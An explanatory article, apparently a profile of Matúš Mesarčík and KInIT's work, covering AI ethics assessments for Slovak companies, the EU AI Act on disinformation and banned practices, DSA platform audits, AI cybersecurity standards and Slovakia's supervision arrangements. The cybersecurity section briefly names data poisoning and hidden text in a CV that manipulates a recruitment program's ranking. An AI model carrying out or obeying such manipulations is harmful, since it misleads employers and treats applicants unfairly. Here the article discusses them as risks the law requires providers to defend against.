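The KInIT team had addressed part of this criticism in the 2022 workshop paper. Gavorník and colleagues warned of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that require the least change, and "bluewashing", in which it makes a show of ethics with superficial measures. They admitted that ALTAI's vague questions contribute to both. They proposed tying each principle to a specific risk and a design change, and having outside facilitators explain unclear questions and the conflicts between requirements. They expected this to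 help at least partly.

It probably helps against superficial ethics, since a company will find it harder to hide behind a list of named risks and tasks than behind a statement of values. It does less to answer van Dijk and Casiraghi. If the ethics assessment closely follows the GDPR and the AI Act, it is hard to tell what ethics adds. If it goes well beyond them, a company can no longer justify the cost as part of compliance.

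The three published rows on facial recognition show the difficulty, because a careful lawyer would have found the problem in each. Forced recognition raises the question of free consent under the GDPR, and lack of awareness falls under the GDPR's duties to inform people. The AI Act addresses over-reliance in its article on human oversight, which mentions the tendency to trust a system's output too much.

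*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), an industry case study, argues that the case for ethics assessment is stronger where the law requires little. According to the study, most AI systems are not high-risk under the Act, and a legal use can still deserve scrutiny. KInIT's work with companies offers some examples.

### Three company assessments

Mesarčík helped assess a sentiment analysis tool for the communications agency Seesame. The tool analyses the feelings people express in social media posts. KInIT's *Seesame* lists him on the project team with Podroužek and Gavorník. In a series of workshops, researchers from both organisations mapped the stakeholders and found risks to explainability, accuracy and human autonomy. Juraj Caránek, a partner at Seesame, said the workshops produced specific tasks for the product backlog, the developers' list of planned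 work. He added that his team now considered both what the law required and how a data leak could affect people's lives.

The reviewers had close ties to the tool's developers. KInIT's own language researchers had developed it with Seesame, one of the companies that paid for the institute's launch.

KInIT has not named the facilitators of its assessments for Elv.ai and Xolution, so it is unclear whether Mesarčík took part. Elv.ai moderates social media comments using AI and human annotators. According to KInIT's *ELV.AI*, seven of the company's staff, including its chief executive, met four facilitators six times between April and September. The staff already worried about censorship, privacy, unfair classification of users, and clients trusting the system too much.

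The stakeholder map showed that managers and annotators were strongly affected and knew it. Social media users, clients and the clients' moderators were also strongly affected but had little awareness of it. The risk list contained 2 very high and 18 high risks, but KInIT's summary does not specify which they were. The problems it describes include hiding too many comments, putting users in the wrong category, processing children's data and harming the annotators' well-being. The harm to annotators is a good example of what an ethical review can add, because the GDPR and the AI Act contain little about people whose job is to read abusive content.

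Xolution's X-bot automates business processes and can work with emails, support tickets and chat conversations. KInIT's *Xolution* reports six meetings from January to May, with seven employees and three facilitators. The map of indirect stakeholders included users' relatives and the competitors of Xolution's clients, two groups that a legal check could easily miss. The risks included system errors, workers losing their skills, and the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a computer program with human understanding.

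None of this tests whether the method prepares a company for a conformity assessment. Comment moderation and text sentiment analysis are not on the Act's high-risk list, and X-bot would fall under that list only if a client used it for a listed purpose such as recruitment.

### Evidence of results

The participants valued the workshops. Xolution's co-chief executive called them "a real eye-opener", and Elv.ai's chief technical officer said the facilitators had given form to concerns the team could not quite grasp. These comments show that people learned something, but not that the products changed. In its accounts, KInIT does not report how many countermeasures the companies carried out or whether any of them reduced harm. There is also no comparison with a team that used ALTAI without the additions, which would be the obvious way to find out how much the additions help.

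The participants in the assessments were mostly people who build and sell the systems. Elv.ai's staff and the facilitators estimated how moderation affects social media users, but KInIT does not report that any users checked the estimate. Gavorník and colleagues had already identified the participation of affected people as an unsolved problem in 2022. KInIT advised Elv.ai to validate the results with stakeholders, including indirect ones, and to measure the effect of its countermeasures. This work could conveniently start with the 20 most serious risks, particularly if someone outside KInIT scored them again.

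KInIT has continued to teach and adjust the method. Its *ESSAI 2025* (2025) describes a summer school course on ethification and ethics-based assessment. The course adds exposure to likelihood and severity as a third factor in risk. Students also learn to name the person responsible for each countermeasure. The reading list includes the 2023 article and Munn's paper *The uselessness of AI ethics*.

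KInIT also helps run an annual prize for Slovak companies, judged by the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. Elv.ai was a finalist in 2025, according to KInIT's *AI AWARDS 2026* (2026). This is some recognition for the company but not an independent check of the assessment, because Podroužek, who leads KInIT's ethics team, also chairs the prize's expert committee. Two of KInIT's corporate supporters, Innovatrics and O2, have also been finalists.

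## 2024 to 2026: the final AI Act, disinformation and Slovak policy

After the EU adopted the AI Act, Mesarčík wrote less about what the law should contain and more about what it covers. He wrote about disinformation, among other subjects, which the 2021 stance paper had raised in its requests on deepfakes and the attention economy. In *Regulating AI for a truthful tomorrow* (2025), Mesarčík and Natália Slosiarová, a doctoral student at KInIT, reviewed the literature on how people use AI to create, spread and counter misleading information. They then assessed how far the Act can regulate these uses.

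### AI and disinformation

In *Regulating the Unseen*, the Czech legal scholar Denemark (2025) examines only covert manipulation. He divides a disinformation campaign into three steps. AI first generates the false text, images or voices. Profiling software then picks the people most likely to believe them and adapts the message to their personalities. Finally, bots like, share and comment on the posts to make them look popular.

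The table applies the final Act to these steps and to the detection of false content.

| Use of AI | Main rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faking a video or voice | Provider marks the output; deployer discloses the deepfake | People who want to deceive are unlikely to comply |
| Writing false articles | Provider marks the output; deployer discloses text on matters of public interest | No disclosure if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
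| Exploiting people's weaknesses | Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | Both require actual or likely significant harm |
| Running bots that talk to users | Provider ensures that people know they are dealing with AI | The platform hosting the bot has no such duty |
| Influencing votes | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Campaign tools whose output voters never see are exempt |
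| Detecting false content | Usually no specific duty | No required level of accuracy |

The manipulation ban is the strictest of these rules and probably the hardest to apply. A regulator must show that the technique led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that it caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Denemark points out that the regulator does not have to prove intent, because the effect is enough. KInIT's *The AI Act Chronicles*, a series of explanatory blog posts, gives the same interpretation of the ban and notes that the Act does not define "significant harm".

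Denemark's example from Romania shows how much a regulator would have to prove. In the 2024 presidential campaign, a network of TikTok bots inflated view, like and comment counts for the candidate Călin Georgescu. A bot that only clicks "like" may be too simple to count as AI. Even with a more advanced bot, the regulator would have to show that it changed how people voted and that this was a significant harm.

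Denemark calls all these techniques "subliminal", which does not suit deepfakes very well. Viewers can see a fake video but don't know that it is fake, so the ban's phrase "deceptive techniques" fits better. He also cites Article 3(6) for a narrower definition of harm, but that provision defines an importer. The words he quotes come from Article 6(3), on when an Annex III system is not considered high-risk, and do not settle what harm means in the ban.

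He is too pessimistic on two other points. He writes that disinformation systems are not high-risk, but Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. He also fears that propagandists could avoid labelling a deepfake by calling it satire. The Act relaxes the labelling duty for evidently satirical or artistic works, but the creator must still disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

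One weakness of the labelling rules is that a person who uses AI for purely private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so they do not have to disclose anything. Content can also mislead without being false, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) argues that merely biased AI output does not seem to qualify as misinformation or disinformation.

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address systemic risks, which may include disinformation (recital 110). Denemark considers these duties too vague. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, is more specific because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. But signing is voluntary, and smaller models fall outside these duties.

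The Act places few requirements on AI that counters disinformation. Providers must add hidden marks to AI output, which should help detection tools. But an unmarked video may still be fake, because its maker may have removed the mark or used a tool that never added one. A detection tool can also wrongly flag a true post, and the user then has to rely mainly on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

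### The consultation on banned practices

KInIT and the Slovak Academy of Sciences wanted the Commission to explain the bans more clearly. KInIT reported in January 2025 that they had responded to the Commission's consultation, but it did not say who wrote the submission, so Mesarčík's part in it is unknown.

Their main concern was recommendation algorithms on social media. They said these already increase the losses of compulsive buyers, show distressing content to people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and draw children into unhealthy habits. They also compared platforms' analysis of behaviour with social scoring, and worried that personalisation could lead to unfair treatment and trap people in bubbles of disinformation.

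The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that they are not binding. They partly meet the request on children by giving the example of a game that studies how children behave and uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing. Adults are harder to protect under this ban because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Long-lasting depression may count as a disability, but it is less clear that compulsive buying does.

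The guidelines are less helpful on social scoring. They generally exclude lawful targeted advertising from the ban if it uses relevant data and does not treat people unfairly. A filter bubble would be hard to fit under the ban anyway, because someone would have to show that a score led to unfavourable treatment.

The two institutions also asked about emotion recognition at work and in schools, which the Act allows only for medical or safety reasons. They feared that organisations would use safety as a pretext, and mentioned the frequent unfounded threats against institutions in Slovakia. The guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft. This does not fully answer the Slovak concern, since a school that receives a bomb threat can say it is protecting lives. The school would still have to show that reading pupils' emotions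 was necessary and proportionate.

Finally, they asked for more precise wording in the ban on biometric categorisation, though guidelines cannot change the ban's wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the bans may still break another law, such as the GDPR.

### Auditing social media algorithms

For the largest platforms, the DSA is often more relevant than the AI Act. It requires them to assess and reduce risks to public debate, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. They compared how the auditors had checked three sets of rules:

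- platforms must explain their recommendation algorithms and give users options to control them
- they must not show minors advertising based on profiling
- they must not target advertising using sensitive personal data

The auditors had used different methods to check the same rules, and their technical tests often lacked depth. They followed a general assurance standard rooted in financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents and samples of code, interview managers, watch procedures and repeat some of them. Solarova and colleagues argued that this approach works for accounting controls, which rarely change, but not for an algorithm that constantly responds to its users.

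A platform's own explanations can also be wrong. The authors cite earlier research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to certain accounts, even though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be assessing the platform with the platform's own incorrect information. The authors also warn that auditors may depend financially on the platforms they audit.

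They proposed adding "algorithmic auditing", in which researchers simulate users and record how the platform responds. To check the rule on minors, for example, an auditor could create several teenage accounts, give some of them a strong interest in football and see whether their advertisements changed.

This would test the platform's behaviour rather than its documentation, but the results would need careful interpretation. The platform might show football advertisements because of the video being watched, without profiling the viewer. According to the paper, small choices, such as session length, can change an audit's conclusions. This also applies to audits with simulated users, so auditors would need to publish their settings and repeat the tests.

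### KInIT's guides to the AI Act

Besides the bans, the blog series covers the Act's scope and fundamental rights. The posts on all three topics are unsigned, so they show the institute's reading of the Act, not necessarily Mesarčík's.

The post on scope in KInIT's *The AI Act Chronicles* gives the example of a Berlin hospital that sends MRI scans to a company in India, which analyses them with its own AI system and returns a diagnostic report. The Act applies even though nobody has sold the system in the EU, because the hospital uses its output there. The post also says that the Act applies whenever a system's output affects people in the EU. This is broader than the Act's own test, which is whether the output is used in the EU.

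The January 2025 post on fundamental rights lists providers of high-risk systems, certain deployers, police forces that use real-time facial recognition and some providers of general-purpose models among those who must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This makes the duty look wider than it is, because providers' duty to consider fundamental rights in their risk management is separate.

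KInIT recommends that anyone who suspects an effect on fundamental rights should consider an assessment, even where the Act does not require one. It gives a sound reason, which is that people can sue over a violation whatever the system's risk class. KInIT also uses the post to advertise its own assessment, a couple of workshops and a report, so it stands to gain from the advice, though a small organisation may well need the help.

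KInIT's *Everything You Wanted to Know About the EU AI Act*, published in August 2025, announced a workshop that Mesarčík was to lead that September. He planned to explain the reasons for the Act, the banned and high-risk systems, and the rules for low-risk systems and general-purpose models. Slovak companies still seem to need such explanations. In *Nová ústava pre marketing* (2026), the law firm HAVEL & PARTNERS describes a marketing industry in which some firms ignore the Act and others panic and hold back their AI projects.

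### Cybersecurity standards and certification

Mesarčík, Michal Rampášek and Jozef Andraško also addressed which security rules apply to companies' AI products in *Evolving Cybersecurity of AI-Featured Digital Products and Services*, an article for a 2025 special issue of *Computer Law & Security Review*. Its main point, according to Comenius University Faculty of Law's *Publishing an article in a prestigious foreign journal!* (2024), is that harmonised standards are becoming more legally important even where companies do not have to follow them.

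The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and inputs designed to make the system fail, but it does not specify the tests. For security, a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can give a provider the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. A provider may use another method but must justify it.

A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for digital products in general, while the AI Act adds rules specific to AI (AI Office, 2025). For example, the maker of a recruitment program that employers install on their own computers would have to fix ordinary software flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act would also require it to prevent applicants from manipulating the program's ranking with hidden text in a CV.

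CEN-CENELEC's standard for AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. In May 2026 it reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it, and publication is planned for January 2027. That would leave providers less than a year before the rules for Annex III high-risk systems apply. The Commission must also approve the standard and publish a reference to it before providers can benefit from the presumption of conformity.

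Reliance on standards is also a political problem, because if most companies follow them, the technical committees that write them decide in practice how secure an AI system must be. *The risk of unreliable standards* argues that certification under the Act needs more detail and a larger role for stakeholders. Van Dijk and Casiraghi had made a similar complaint about ethical principles written by expert groups without a democratic mandate.

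In *Vplyv regulácie umelej inteligencie na legislatívu kybernetickej bezpečnosti vo verejnej správe* (2024), an article on cybersecurity in Slovak public administration, Šimko and Mesarčík compare the AI Act with the safety rules for medical devices and electronics, and stress that it leaves much of the responsibility to companies. The Act says little about cybersecurity or public administration, so they conclude that authorities must also apply the separate laws on these subjects. Some details are out of date. The article gives the highest fine as 6.5 percent of turnover and cites Article 71, but the final Act sets it at 7 percent in Article 99.

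### Adviser and commentator

Mesarčík has also worked on the rules outside his publications, including in the expert group on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than a thousand participants. KInIT does not describe his contribution, so it is unclear whether he shaped the text. He also advises public authorities on data protection, AI governance and cybersecurity, and the Slovak Constitutional Court has cited his research.

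He often explains AI to a general audience, and KInIT's *Matúš Mesarčík in the Media* lists interviews on television, radio and a podcast. On the public broadcaster RTVS he discussed whether the AI Act would deal with all the risks of AI, and in another interview he warned against relying on it too much. He spoke about self-driving cars and human supervision on the news channel TA3. He also spoke at a meetup KInIT organised with Innovatrics about turning the principles of trustworthy AI into legal compliance, according to KInIT's *Better_AI_Meetup*.

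In the podcast he stressed the importance of authorities that make sure companies follow the rules. KInIT's list includes no comment from him on the 2026 omnibus or on Slovakia's plans for supervision.

### Supervision in Slovakia

Slovakia was slow to settle who would enforce the AI Act. A draft law gave the main role to the Ministry of Investment, Regional Development and Informatization and made other authorities responsible for their own sectors. It was meant to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*, but public bodies were still commenting on a draft that February. It is unclear whether parliament has since passed the law.

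In the meantime, Slovakia has relied on existing authorities. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia* describes the position in December 2025:

| Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Slovak Trade Inspection | Consumer products and services |
| Office for Personal Data Protection | Use of personal data, including automated processing |
| National Security Authority | Cybersecurity and, from January 2026, the security of digital products |
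| National Bank of Slovakia | Banks and other financial firms that use AI |

An amendment to the law on product conformity, in force since January 2026, also lets Slovakia enforce some of the AI Act's duties and penalties.

The ministry also has plans for AI in the public sector. Liska's presentation in *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* proposes an ethics board at the ministry and a central register in which authorities would have to enter their AI systems before using them. There is no evidence that Mesarčík would sit on the board. The 2021 stance paper names his colleagues Bieliková and Podroužek, but not him, as members of Slovakia's AI ethics committee.

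According to Bird & Bird's *Slovakia*, the country has also named the data protection office and the Public Defender of Rights to protect fundamental rights under the Act. Such bodies may request documents about high-risk systems and, if these are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to test a system. In comments on the draft law, the defender warned that the office can use these powers only within its existing mandate (Verejný ochranca práv, 2026). That mandate covers public authorities but excludes police investigators, prosecutors and courts. The defender could therefore look into a welfare office's software, but not a private employer's recruitment program or a system used by a police investigator. The data protection office can examine how those systems use personal data, but its main expertise does not cover every right they may affect.
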